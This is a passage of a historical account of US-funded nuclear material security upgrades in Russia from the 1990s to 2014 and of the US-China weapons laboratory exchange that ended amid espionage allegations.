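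The comparison slightly favors the laboratories, which already had natural counterparts at Sarov and Snezhinsk, while the diplomats dealt mostly with civilian institutes. Starting work at a site sooner also did not mean finishing it sooner. The Americans and Russians completed ten of the government route's small sites by July 1998, but at Sarov only 5 of 40 buildings had even partial systems by February 2001. Still, the laboratories gained access to Russia's main weapons institute within months, for less than $2 million, after two years of diplomacy had produced a plan for a fuel line that posed almost no risk.

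### One upgrade, from first contact to handover

Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute was among the first buildings upgraded, and it became the showpiece. The institute did not belong to Minatom, so the American laboratories could deal with it more easily than with Sarov. They signed the contract in June 1994, began installing equipment in August and had largely finished by the end of the year.

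At most sites, a joint team first assessed how somemight steal the material and how likely the existing guards and locks were to stop the theft. The team then made what the Energy Department called rapid upgrades, which took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, put seals on containers and marked off areas that only certain staff could enter. Sites also barred anyone from handling nuclear material alone.

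Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and included motion detectors, cameras, a central station where guards could watch the alarms, and computerised accounts of the material. The team also installed portal monitors at the exits to detect radiation from anything a person or vehicle was carrying. A little lead can block the weak radiation from highly enriched uranium, so a well-secured exit also has a metal detector.

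The parts of such a system depend on each other. If the guards need ten minutes to reach a vault, the barriers beyond the first sensor have to delay a thief for longer than that. A fence that he climbs before any alarm sounds adds nothing to the delay. The department therefore preferred to put sensors and barriers close to the material, where they would also work against employees already inside the fence. At Mayak the teams laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. At other sites they later moved the guards' quarters closer to the vaults.

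In December 1994, after the system was installed, senior American officials toured Building 116 during a meeting of the commission led by Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. Specialists from Minatom plants all over Russia came to see the system in February 1995. Mikhailov later had the demonstration materials moved to his office, where he showed them to hundreds of officials. Rose Gottemoeller, who was then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that Minatom began seeking out the Americans, who had given up approaching it.

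Training and upkeep took longest. The Americans paid for warranties and spare parts, taught staff to run the equipment and helped write operating procedures. They also supported two national training centres and a two-year graduate course at the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute. The US Department of Energy at first expected to help each site for up to three years after installation. It had assumed that Russia's economy would be stable by 2000, but it collapsed in August 1998 and many sites could not afford the parts. In 2002 Congress ordered the department to prepare Russia to run the whole system at its own expense by January 2013.

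The Energy Department gave the money to its national laboratories, which signed contracts directly with the Russian sites. American specialists designed the systems with their Russian colleagues, and the sites were responsible for running them. One early participant recalled that half the equipment in the first demonstration was Russian. Later teams chose more Russian equipment because the sites could repair it more easily.

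Once the equipment was installed, it was effectively Russia's, and the Americans needed permission to go in and maintain it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes a site where the Americans completed their upgrades in 1998. Russia kept them out from 1999 to 2002, and when they returned, the systems were in such bad condition that repairs cost the U.S. Department of Energy about $800,000.

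### Budgets, buildings and tonnes

The laboratories' program began cheaply, spending $14 million in fiscal years 1994 and 1995 combined, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (March 1996). Its success brought in more money. Talmadge puts funding for all the material security work at more than $40 million in fiscal 1995, nearly $100 million in 1996 and almost $115 million in 1997. Congress appropriated $150 million for 2000, and the figure for 2001 was over $170 million. By September 2000 the Energy Department had spent $557.9 million in Russia, including $134.9 million to install systems at the weapons laboratories and plants.

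In 1995 the department expected to finish installation by 2002 for $400 million. Five years later it expected to spend $2.2 billion and continue until 2020, partly because it had found three times as many buildings that needed work.

| Buildings with weapons-usable material in Russia | February 2001 | September 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on the department's list | 252 | 195 |
| All planned upgrades finished | 81 (32%) | 109 (56%) |
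| Rapid upgrades only | 34 (13%) | 51 (26%) |
| Finished buildings in the weapons complex | 9 of 127 (7%) | 41 of 124 (33%) |
| Material in buildings with at least rapid upgrades | 192 of 603 tonnes | About 300 of 600 tonnes, including some in other former Soviet states |

The 2006 column leaves out 15 buildings in other countries, which GAO's totals include. The rise from 32 to 56 per cent somewhat overstates the progress, partly because the department counted 57 fewer buildings in 2006, nearly all of them civilian or naval. At some large plants it had also begun to count storage areas within a single building as separate buildings. Even so, the number of finished buildings in the weapons complex more than quadrupled.

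GAO also objected to the department's use of the word "secured" for any building with rapid upgrades. By that definition, the department had secured 175 of 210 buildings in all countries by 2006, but 51 of those 175 had not yet received the rest of the equipment. Most of the protection against insiders, whom the department considered the greatest threat, came in the comprehensive stage, which added measures such as bar codes and computerised accounts.

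How well the finished systems worked depended on the people using them. By September 2000, an expert review team from the national laboratories had examined 30 of the 40 Russian sites and concluded that the upgrades were reducing the risk of theft at 22 of them. GAO's auditors visited nine sites and agreed that the systems were helping, but found problems at three. At one, staff left the gate to the central store open during the day to avoid using the combination locks. At another, guards ignored the metal detectors when the auditors set them off. The third had new containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some stood empty while the material stayed in old ones.

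The aid also gave sites a reason to hold on to their uranium. From 1999 the department paid to move material into fewer buildings and to dilute some of it until it was useless for weapons. Officials at Luch, which did the diluting, told GAO that other institutes were reluctant to send them uranium because they expected more American money if they kept it. By December 2000 the scheme had diluted about 1.6 tonnes but had not emptied any buildings. Some sites made more progress outside the scheme, such as the institute at Obninsk, which reduced the number of its buildings with nuclear material from 22 to 7.

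In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of the history he edited, Hecker (2023) judges the work by Russia's record of no serious nuclear accident, very little lost material and no stolen weapons. It is hard to say how much credit the Americans can take for this. In 2006, about half of the material was still in buildings without any American upgrade, and there is no known case of a bomb's worth disappearing from those either. Russian guards, the closed cities and luck must all have played some part. The case for the upgrades does not depend on a near miss, though, because a place like Building 116 would have been easy to rob and making that harder cost little.

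### The dispute over access

The Americans needed to enter the buildings to see what kind of material was inside, design a system to suit it, and check that the Russians had installed the equipment and were using it. Russian secrecy law barred foreigners from the most sensitive buildings. In early 2001 the American teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings on their list, and 93 of the 104 were in the weapons complex.

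In the autumn of 1995 the laboratories had agreed on "assurances" that could take the place of a visit. Russian officials would certify in writing that the work was complete, their institutes would send technical reports, and photographs and video would show the equipment in use. These assurances allowed upgrades to start in the most sensitive buildings at Sarov and Snezhinsk. In the winter of 1997–98 the Energy Department and Minatom agreed in writing to use the same method at the four plants that assembled and dismantled Russia's warheads.

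The department then changed its mind. Mid-level officials who had taken over the program wanted common standards for every site, and in 1998 they set up the expert review team to enforce them. The team would not accept assurances in place of physical access. In September 1999 the department suspended new work at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four warhead plants. The next month the two governments signed an agreement that allowed assurances where Russian law kept Americans out, but according to Talmadge the department did not lift the suspension.

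Talmadge blames the department for this setback, and the dates support her, because Russian law had kept foreigners out of these buildings all along while American policy on assurances had changed. But the officials had some evidence for their position. At Tomsk-7, a plant in Siberia, an American team installed systems without checking what they would protect, and the material posed little risk. At Sarov, the Americans gave Russians equipment to install in closed buildings, and the review team judged that the risk of theft there was still high.

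Accepting assurances meant that some money would go to the wrong places, but refusing them left hundreds of tonnes of material without better protection. The suspension made sense only if it was likely to win access to the sites, and it did not do so quickly. In January 2000 the department again allowed alternatives to a visit, such as video and written certificates, with case-by-case approval. In 2003 GAO found that an access agreement signed in September 2001 had made little difference. The two sides made progress after working out further substitutes for visits, including remote video monitoring, and in June 2005 they signed a joint plan for 20 sites.

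Two Russian warhead plants stayed closed to Americans. The department invited senior Russian officials to Pantex, the Texas plant that does the same work, but Rosatom did not return the invitation. It also turned down offers of help that would not have required Americans to enter the plants, so access cannot have been the only obstacle, at least at those two sites.

### Proof, taxes and the fear of helping Russia's army

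The department protected its money mainly by withholding payment until a site had proved, in the way its contract specified, that it had done the work. This gave the Russian institutes a strong reason to finish installing the equipment, but none to maintain it once they had been paid. GAO criticised the department in 2001 for having no system to check whether equipment still worked years later, and in 2007 for not tracking whether Russia would be able to run the systems alone.

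Taxes were a smaller problem. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* of March 2000 discussed program money that had paid Russian taxes instead of improving security. By 2006 the department was paying for a project on taxation and customs alongside its projects on guards and transport.

Liability was more serious, since no American laboratory wanted its staff to face a Russian court after an accident. The Nunn-Lugar umbrella agreement gave American personnel immunities and legal protection. A similar dispute helped stall the warhead safety exchange after 2005, but the material security program could continue under the umbrella agreement. When that agreement expired in June 2013, the two governments moved the work to a protocol under a 2003 multilateral agreement on cleaning up nuclear sites in Russia. The protocol gave the program a narrower legal basis until it ended.

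American critics also argued that the aid subsidised Russia's weapons, because it could let Russia spend on missiles what it would otherwise have spent on security. But in the mid-1990s Russia almost certainly would not have bought the security equipment itself, because its institutes could not pay their staff on time. The aid therefore freed very little money. The objection became stronger as Russia's finances recovered, and the 2013 deadline limited how long the aid could continue.

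The United States also restricted the kind of help it gave. The Energy Department could provide guards with helmets, radios, winter uniforms and vehicles, but it could not give them weapons or ammunition or pay their salaries. The rules were stricter for warhead storage sites, which the Energy and Defense departments were helping to protect in a separate effort that had cost about $920 million by 2006. In January 2003 the National Security Council largely prohibited aid to operational sites because it might strengthen Russia's forces. Better fences and alarms could make an active missile or submarine base more effective. The Energy Department then stopped further help to 22 sites.

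Hecker responds to a broader version of the charge, that the United States should have left Russia to deal with its own decaying nuclear complex in the 1990s. He answers that this would have been reckless, because stolen material might have been used against anyone. His answer is convincing for the 1990s, when Russia could not pay, but it leaves open how long the United States should have kept paying once Russia could.

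### Officials take over

The program's success in winning money also changed who ran it. In early 1997 several of the laboratories' supporters left the US government, and Energy Department officials merged the laboratory program with the government one. The officials had reasonable complaints. Scientists had chosen projects building by building, sometimes to please their Russian partners or to promote their own laboratory's products. A program with a budget of over $100 million a year needed priorities, and Congress would hold the department responsible for mistakes.

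But the new managers wrote their 1998 standards without consulting anyone in Russia and applied them to projects already under way. They froze or cancelled some of these projects, which embarrassed the scientists who had negotiated them. Headquarters officials began joining every trip. Russian participants complained that they were taking orders from managers who knew little about nuclear security. Hecker said that in about two years the laboratories had gone "from being the brains of the program to being the hands."

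Something similar happened in Russia at about the same time. Mikhailov, who had protected the work from the security services, resigned in 1998. Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB that year and president in 2000. Former FSB officers took senior posts in Minatom, Russian newspapers carried stories about American spying at nuclear sites, and American specialists had to wait six weeks for a visa. The FSB had trusted American scientists more than American officials, but it was now dealing mainly with officials.

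Talmadge argues that this shift towards bureaucratic control explains the slowdown better than the idea that the easy sites came first, because the laboratories had begun with some of the most sensitive ones. She also points to the work on fuel for the Russian navy's reactors, which was managed separately and kept succeeding while the rest faltered. But that comparison is weaker than it looks, because seeing a store of reactor fuel does not show anyone how a warhead works. American teams had access to all 36 naval fuel buildings in 2001, whereas the navy let them inside only seven of its warhead sites and made them view the others from outside. Both governments tightened their control within about two years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much damage each of them did.

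### Who stopped what, and what was left

Work continued through the 2000s, and the presidents' meeting at Bratislava in February 2005 gave it another push. But Russia increasingly saw itself as not needing aid. In 2010 GAO reported doubts about Moscow's political commitment and expected the handover of responsibility to Russia to miss its 2013 deadline. Congress extended the deadline to January 2018. The Americans were gradually passing responsibility to the Russian sites when the relationship broke down over Ukraine.

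After the crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet or attend each other's conferences. The United States imposed sanctions and withheld approval for cooperation on science and nuclear energy, but was willing to continue the security work. Russia wanted the science and energy projects but no longer wanted Americans improving security at its plants. In Hecker's view, each government treated what the other wanted as a favour it could withhold.

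In December 2014 Russia ended nearly all of the joint security work. From fiscal year 2015, the US Congress largely prohibited the National Nuclear Security Administration, which by then ran the program, from paying for new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but Congress tightened the conditions for a waiver from fiscal year 2017, and no secretary had issued one by early 2020.

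GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes the state of the work when it stopped. The program was then supporting 25 sites and had finished many of its projects, but the records were too incomplete for GAO to calculate a percentage. One site still had to install several kilometres of new fence, guard towers and sensors. At another, the Americans had set aside $1 million to move the guards' building closer and $300,000 for new alarm software, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing either contract. The sites had become better at running their own systems. In the American assessments, high ratings had risen by about half since 2010 and low ratings had fallen by about half.

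A little of the work survived. Russia let some contracts run to completion, and the Americans continued to help Rostekhnadzor, the Russian civilian nuclear regulator, with 11 regulations. They could do this despite the ban by sharing the costs and classing the work as an exchange of good practice instead of assistance. The equipment stayed too, although some of the early cameras and monitors were already obsolete in 2014.

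The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2020 that almost everything the US government knew about security inside the Russian sites dated from 2014 or earlier. Outside experts thought Russia was probably still guarding against armed attackers but doing too little about theft by its own employees. The people GAO interviewed thought any new cooperation would have to be between equals, with training and technical visits in place of American-funded equipment. They also said Russia would discuss nuclear security only together with nuclear energy, safety and science, a condition the United States had refused in the past. GAO asked to interview Russian officials for the report, but the Russian government declined.

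## How the US–China laboratory exchange was set up and controlled

The American laboratories' work with China was far smaller than their work with Russia. At its peak, the US–China lab-to-lab program paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists a year at each of the three weapons laboratories, and officials from six parts of the US government oversaw them. Chinese physicists had sought ties with Los Alamos for 16 years before the US government approved this limited program.

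### Yang Fujia's introductions, 1978–90

Most of the early contacts went through Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. As a young researcher in Copenhagen in the 1960s, he got to know Ray Nix, an American who later joined the theory division at Los Alamos. In July 1978 Yang visited Los Alamos with a delegation invited by the US National Academy of Sciences and gave a talk on using X-rays to study a 2,500-year-old Chinese sword.

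The laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, met another Chinese physicist at a banquet in Washington the following January. Asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science," not knowing that the man was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. Yang then invited Agnew to China. By the time he went, Agnew had left Los Alamos to run General Atomics, a nuclear company. He agreed to a second trip only if he could see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the north-west. Yang arranged it, and Hecker believes that Agnew's visit in 1982 was the first by anyone from the West. Agnew walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' permission, took home pieces of drilled rock for Los Alamos to analyse. The samples could help Americans estimate the yields of Chinese tests from a distance.

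Yang's 2022 obituary in a Chinese magazine explained how a university professor could open such a secret site to a former head of Los Alamos. One of the founders of the bomb program had tried to recruit him in 1960, others had become his friends, and he had worked at Lop Nur, including on a test in 1984. Yang was a genuine academic but also the weapons program's main link with Los Alamos. In June 1988 he brought five CAEP scientists to the laboratory, among them Yu Min, whom the Chinese call the father of their hydrogen bomb.

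In 1989 Yang invited John Hopkins, who led the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos and had once run its tests, to see Lop Nur. The Chinese army's suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests delayed the trip by a year. Hopkins went in June 1990 with his wife Adele, a chemist who also worked on weapons; two Los Alamos colleagues, Terry Hawkins and Danny Stillman; and Robert Daniel, an intelligence official from the Energy Department. Hawkins and Stillman knew about nuclear weapons but, like Daniel, had ties to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full-fledged weapons scientists. They still let all five in and also showed them several CAEP sites, including the one at Mianyang.

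Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who handled the laboratory's Chinese affairs, discusses these contacts in his chapter of Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues' *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford University critique of the Cox Report. In his view, their only particular aim was for the United States to learn more about a program it knew little about. Hecker thinks the Chinese also wanted to learn, though less about warheads than about how Americans organised and ran a weapons laboratory. So both countries were using the visits to gather information long before anyone drew up rules for them.

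### "No mixing"

In February 1994 Yang brought five more visitors to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included Hu Side, who soon became head of CAEP, and General Qian Shaojun of COSTIND, the military commission that controlled CAEP. At Livermore they heard about cleaning up polluted land, working with industry and arms control. They also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since the Chinese had shown Hopkins their own test site, but the Energy Department refused.

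Yang invited Hecker to China all the same, and Hecker went in March, mainly to find out whether Chinese plutonium and uranium were as exposed as Russia's. He had expected similar turmoil but did not find it. At CIAE, the civilian institute outside Beijing, even the new buildings looked run-down and security was lax or missing, which he attributed to years of isolation and lack of expertise. Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, gives another reason for American concern. Chinese officials had described their system as similar to the Soviet one, so a domestic crisis might expose the same weaknesses. However, China had much less to guard. Busch cites estimates of 2 to 6 tonnes of plutonium and 15 to 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, at most about a twentieth of Russia's stock.

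Hu Side was to host Hecker's next trip. In a fax of 22 May, Yang advised Hecker that if he came as a scientist he could work directly with Hu and CAEP, but if he came as an official he would have to go to COSTIND. He added, "no mixing." Yang then withdrew from the arrangements.

Hecker learned why the advice mattered when he reached Mianyang in October. CAEP's director could approve foreign visits himself and, within Chinese law, agree to work with outside scientific institutions and even private companies. But if a foreign government official was involved, the decision went to a ministry or a military commission.

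The roles of scientist and official were never as separate as Yang suggested. A general had just toured Los Alamos as one of his guests. Hawkins, a member of the 1990 party, also went to Mianyang with Hecker as one of four colleagues and gave the talk on nonproliferation there. Still, everyone knew whether a visitor was speaking as a scientist or as an official, and nobody at these meetings could commit a government to anything.

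The October visit also showed that friendly hosts could still withhold information. Hecker found his hosts candid, even about Tiananmen. They told him that they wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests before a test ban, to make their weapons safer, but did not mention that CAEP was carrying out one that week, on 7 October. According to Hui Zhang's 2025 history of Chinese testing, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile.

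### Who started the program

Hecker and his colleagues had meanwhile been seeking permission in Washington. They wrote a white paper, dated 31 May 1994, for Charles Curtis, the undersecretary of energy who had just approved the material-security work in Russia. They described the history of the contacts and what the Americans had gathered about China's weapons, and argued that the Energy Department could not reduce nuclear danger worldwide without working with other nuclear states. Representatives of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had formed a joint steering committee after the February visit. On 21 July they completed a fuller proposal, and Energy Department officials took the idea to the State Department.

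In his letter at the end of July, Robert Einhorn, the deputy assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts between its weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. He suggested keeping to nuclear arms control and nonproliferation at first, and considering other subjects, such as chemical weapons or the environment, case by case. The Energy Department replied in October. In January 1995 the directors of the American laboratories formally proposed the work to CAEP, which accepted.

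Prindle begins her account with Einhorn's letter and says the program came out of it and the correspondence that followed. Hecker objects that "it wasn't quite that simple." He sees the letter as formal approval for something scientists had been building for more than a decade. Hecker is right that the laboratories moved first, because they had put two proposals to officials before Einhorn wrote. Di Capua gives some credit to both the scientists and the government, describing a "back-channel" that Los Alamos scientists had opened and a government initiative that followed.

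Each had an interest in their own version. Prindle was managing Sandia's part of a program that existed only as long as Washington saw it as its own policy. Di Capua was defending the program against a congressional committee, so it helped him to show that the government had been in charge from the start. Hecker wanted credit for the scientists and blames officials for what came next. But Prindle's version better explains what the program became, because Einhorn's letter set the limits and the scientists could not widen them.

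Those limits excluded most of what CAEP wanted. Its scientists had given Hecker a list of eight subjects, including lasers, shock waves, accelerators and computational physics. Only one, nuclear proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, clearly matched what Washington would approve. Hecker had recommended starting with basic science to build trust before moving to harder subjects, but the State Department started with the subjects that served American policy.

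Officials had goals besides preventing theft. The United States wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Di Capua calls China the "wild card" in the negotiations. Washington also suspected Chinese companies and institutes of supplying Pakistan's nuclear program. Using scarce contacts with CAEP on these problems made sense, but Hecker thinks the laboratories lost the close ties with weapons researchers that had made the program possible as a result.

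### The rules

The State Department insisted that the contacts be exploratory, respect American sanctions on China, and not give the public the impression that the United States was helping China's nuclear weapons program. The two governments had no agreement covering this kind of work. The program therefore avoided the years of negotiation over liability that the Russians and Americans went through, but neither government had promised to continue.

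The program was nominally unofficial because officials supervised it without joining the technical meetings. Scientists usually made the proposals, which went to the American steering committee, made up of one member from each of the three laboratories. The committee drew up work plans and divided the tasks. Its chairmanship rotated, and only the chairman spoke for the laboratories to CAEP, so the Chinese could not get different answers from each one. The Energy Department paid for the work from its nonproliferation budget and had to approve each activity in advance.

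An interagency group chaired by the State Department oversaw the Energy Department's part in the exchange. Its members also came from the Energy and Defense departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the National Security Council and the White House science office. In 1995 the group approved four subjects: nuclear material security, atmospheric science related to nonproliferation, technology for monitoring nuclear materials, and the technical side of monitoring a test ban. It later added export control, and according to Di Capua the list did not change again.

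CAEP's own steering committee of scientists coordinated and approved everything on the Chinese side. Prindle reported that, during the break-up of COSTIND in 1998, senior officials promised to honour existing agreements, though the institutes' directors expected to need new procedures for future ones.

Hecker tried to loosen the American controls by appealing directly to senior officials, including Curtis and John Deutch, the deputy secretary of defence. Curtis was sympathetic, but most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The Los Alamos members of the steering committee complained that the result would be nothing like their work with the Russians.

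The clearest difference from the exchange with Russia was funding. Each country paid for its own part, so the Americans had no Chinese contracts to audit and no reason to demand entry to a closed building to check that the work had been done. In Russia, disputes over such access delayed projects for years. But without money, the Americans could offer China only knowledge and some equipment for display. They could not replace the locks on a Chinese plutonium store, and nobody proposed that they do so.

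### Protecting secrets at Livermore

Di Capua describes the security arrangements in the most detail, using Livermore as his example. The organisers worried about espionage and about handing over technology in breach of American export law. They also worried that a meeting might confuse official negotiations, that CAEP might use visits to identify experts worth targeting, and that the scientists might later be accused of spying. Di Capua drew up this list after the Cox Report had made such accusations, so hindsight may have influenced it.

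The laboratory already had fenced areas for classified work, which only people with a security clearance and a reason to be there could enter. Chinese visitors could not go into these areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. The unclassified offices and workshops surrounded the fenced areas. Visitors wore badges there, and Chinese guests could see selected places with an escort. The cafeteria, auditorium and visitors' centre were farther out.

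Counterintelligence staff checked the background of each Chinese visitor. They warned American scientists about elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through apparently harmless conversation. They briefed travellers in person before trips to China, using the experiences of earlier travellers, and interviewed them when they returned. Sometimes these interviews showed that a subject or situation needed more attention next time.

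American delegations in China travelled as a group, booked their own hotels and brought their own interpreters. They spoke English in the meetings even if some members knew Chinese, so the whole delegation could follow what each member said and nobody could have a private technical conversation with their Chinese counterparts. Every visit needed approval from the American embassy in Beijing. Its staff briefed the scientists on Chinese politics, and the delegations usually sent their reports home as embassy cables. Di Capua saw this process from the embassy's side as its science counsellor from 1993 to 1997.

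He concludes that the exchanges never came close to information that could help China's weapons program. He was not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible because the exchanges covered subjects such as door sensors and lists of controlled exports, which reveal nothing about a warhead. The controls were weaker when people met outside the official sessions, and the Cox Report placed the danger in those meetings.

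The controls also did not stop Chinese scientists from learning how an American laboratory worked, because such learning was part of the program's purpose. Prindle lists among the program's benefits that it could show CAEP how to set up, staff and manage an arms control group inside a weapons laboratory. If Hecker is right that the Chinese were more interested in American methods of organisation than in particular designs, the program gave them some of what they wanted with Washington's approval. The United States wanted China to have such groups, so it is hard to call this a loss, but the same lessons could also help CAEP run a better weapons laboratory.

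### Workshops, weather and words

The laboratories held workshops in 1996 and 1997 to look for joint projects. One of the first to start was a study of how radioactive gas and dust travel through the air. In June 1997 Livermore and Los Alamos agreed to work on it with the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, CAEP's theory branch in Beijing.

An underground nuclear test can leak radioactive gas, which a monitoring station may detect days later and thousands of kilometres away. Analysts then work out where the gas came from and how much was released, a calculation called source term reconstruction. They use a computer model of the wind to estimate how much a release from a given place would thin out before reaching the station. If the model predicts a reading of 0.002 for every unit of gas released at a site and the station records 0.01, the estimated release is five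 units. But if the true figure is 0.001 per unit, the release was ten units. Because a large distant leak and a small nearby one can produce the same reading, analysts compare readings from several stations and times.

The two sides planned to spend two years running their models on the same sample problems, using data from the Chinese weather bureau. The subject suited cautious rivals because both countries would need such models under a test ban and each could check the other's results. The calculations dealt with wind and dilution rather than the bomb, and neither side had to use data from a real test.

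In August 1997 Sandia and Los Alamos held a workshop in Beijing on controlling nuclear exports. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The American laboratories explained how their weapons scientists help the US government decide which goods to control, review applications for export licences and train customs officers. They also described how they limit their own scientists' contacts abroad. Fortunately, the Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week.

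The Chinese participants asked many questions about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that agree on common controls, and some did not understand what members had to promise. A CAEP representative said that his colleagues were the people in China who knew which technologies were critical and that "the government has to listen to us." According to Prindle, the American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

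The organisers had also hoped to bring CAEP together with the civilian nuclear institutes, whose goods and equipment other countries were more likely to want to buy, but this did not happen. Hsu, a Sandia analyst who had worked on the program for three years, explains why it was difficult in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (1999). Chinese nuclear organisations had strong links to the authorities above them and very weak links to each other. The weapons institutes had moved under COSTIND in the 1980s partly because they thought the nuclear ministry was spending their money on other things. The China National Nuclear Corporation, which replaced the ministry, both sold nuclear goods and regulated the industry, and some of its officials carried two business cards, one for the company and one for the government. The program's contacts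 with both the weapons and civilian sides gave Americans an unusually good view of the division between them and a chance to get them to talk.

Scientists on both sides also prepared an English-Chinese glossary of terms for nuclear material security, which CAEP was reviewing in June 1998. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so when a specialist talked about protection from thieves, listeners could easily think he meant preventing accidents. The glossary did not require either country to disclose anything about its own facilities.

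### The demonstration of July 1998

The program's largest project was a working model of a secure nuclear store at CIAE, about 45 kilometres south-west of Beijing. According to Busch, Chinese plants had tracked nuclear material in paper ledgers until the late 1980s. The government had since issued stricter rules and adopted accounting forms like those used abroad. The demonstration was meant to show officials and plant managers how modern equipment could work as a single system.

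Teams from CAEP, CIAE and the American laboratories prepared it at workshops in the United States during 1997 and 1998. Scientists from CAEP, Los Alamos and Sandia then worked together on the technical specifications, and the two sides set up a website to keep in touch. Besides the neutron counters, the Chinese measuring instruments included detectors for multi-group analysis, a method of determining a sample's mix of isotopes from its gamma rays.

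The division of labour let each side contribute without taking much risk. The Chinese kept their material in their own building and measured it with their own instruments. The Americans brought the parts that connected the instruments, doors and records, because they had more experience with these and the parts revealed nothing about American weapons. CIAE was a civilian institute near the capital, so weapons scientists from both countries could work there without China opening a military site.

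The demonstration almost certainly took place in July 1998, though sources disagree. Di Capua, who helped to prepare it and wrote about it only a year later, dates the dedication to 21 July, after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June. Prindle, writing shortly before the demonstration, also expected it in July. Hecker, whose account came out 28 years afterwards, says it lasted a week in June. The June date may come from the illustrated guide to the system that the two sides published together in English and Chinese, which has that month on its cover page. Eight scientists, including Di Capua, wrote the guide and expected it to be the first of a series.

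The demonstration showed that weapons scientists from the two countries could plan and finish a technical project together. It did not make any Chinese stockpile safer, because the material on show belonged to a research institute and the important stores were elsewhere. CAEP's interest was also limited. In May 1998, one of its senior managers told the Americans that CAEP could work only on protecting nuclear material within China, whereas American laboratories dealt with nuclear material all over the world.

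### What each side refused

China made its best-known request in 1982, long before the program existed, when Agnew's hosts at Lop Nur asked him for help with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. He passed the request on in Washington. By his account, Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

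The legal argument against sharing the locks with China was weaker than it sounds. The treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to give anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, but the locks were not weapons. It also forbids them to help countries without nuclear weapons get them, but China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough for the treaty to count it as a nuclear power. Secrecy was a better reason to hesitate, because by then the Americans were building their locks deep into the warhead. Even so, American officials had publicly described the general idea of the early locks twenty years before, and could have told the Chinese at least as much.

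Chinese scientists raised weapons safety again in the early 1990s. The 1994 Los Alamos white paper suggested that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents and had not designed enough safety into the warheads themselves. The warheads did not seem to be one-point safe. A one-point-safe warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point. China also did not seem to use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by fire or impact.

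Hecker recommended including weapons safety in the exchange, but the State Department left it out. The State Department had a stronger case for this than the Energy Department had over the locks. Whether a warhead is one-point safe depends on the arrangement of its explosive and plutonium, so useful advice would soon have involved its design. The Chinese made some progress on safety alone. They said they had demonstrated insensitive explosives in a nuclear device in their test of 29 July 1996, their last before they signed the test ban. According to the white paper, Russia might already have helped them with the locks.

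The main proposal China refused was a joint study of the seismic waves from mining blasts in both countries, which the Americans suggested in 1996. The network being built to monitor the test ban would pick up many such blasts, and analysts would need to tell them apart from small nuclear tests. CAEP declined because it did not see the work as part of its job. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because the data might help others work out the yields of past tests.

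China's fear was reasonable. Foreign stations had recorded Chinese tests for decades, but their yield estimates depended on an uncertain correction for the local rock, as estimates of Soviet tests had before 1988. Mining blasts of known size and position could help foreign analysts improve the correction and apply it to every old recording. The improvement might have been modest, because a mine is a poor substitute for the test site and miners usually set off their charges in sequence instead of all together. But China had carried out fewer than 50 tests and had reason to guard what each one revealed.

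In 1988 the Americans and Soviets had protected sensitive information by filtering it out of a cable signal. The US and Chinese sides did not invent a similar solution for the mining study, where the useful information and the secret were harder to separate. A better understanding of how seismic waves travelled through Chinese rock also made the old tests easier to interpret. The institute also had less to gain than Moscow had, since nobody was accusing China of breaking a limit on the size of its tests.

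The refusal was not final. In late 1998 the joint steering committee identified seismic verification of the test ban, with the same institute in Xi'an, as one of its next projects. It also planned to try one of the demonstration's techniques at a working Chinese fuel plant, discuss a tabletop rehearsal of a test-ban inspection, and begin talks on verifying a possible treaty to end the production of bomb material. The Cox Report halted the program within months.

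## How espionage allegations ended the US–China exchange

The document that led to the end of the exchange reached the CIA in 1995, the year the American and Chinese steering groups first met. A Chinese informant approached a CIA office in Taiwan and handed over a pile of papers. According to *China* (Kan, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, they included a secret Chinese document from 1988 with design information on the W88, the most advanced American warhead, and technical information on five others. The US Navy's submarine-launched Trident II missile carries the W88, which is small for its power. A country that can make such warheads can put several on one missile, or use a missile light enough to move by truck.

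Since 1992 China had been testing what looked like smaller and lighter warheads. When the papers arrived, American officials were disagreeing about whether Chinese designers had developed these warheads alone. Notra Trulock, the head of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, was convinced that Chinese spies had exploited poor security at the American laboratories. His department began an inquiry, and in September 1995 the FBI opened its own, code-named Kindred Spirit.

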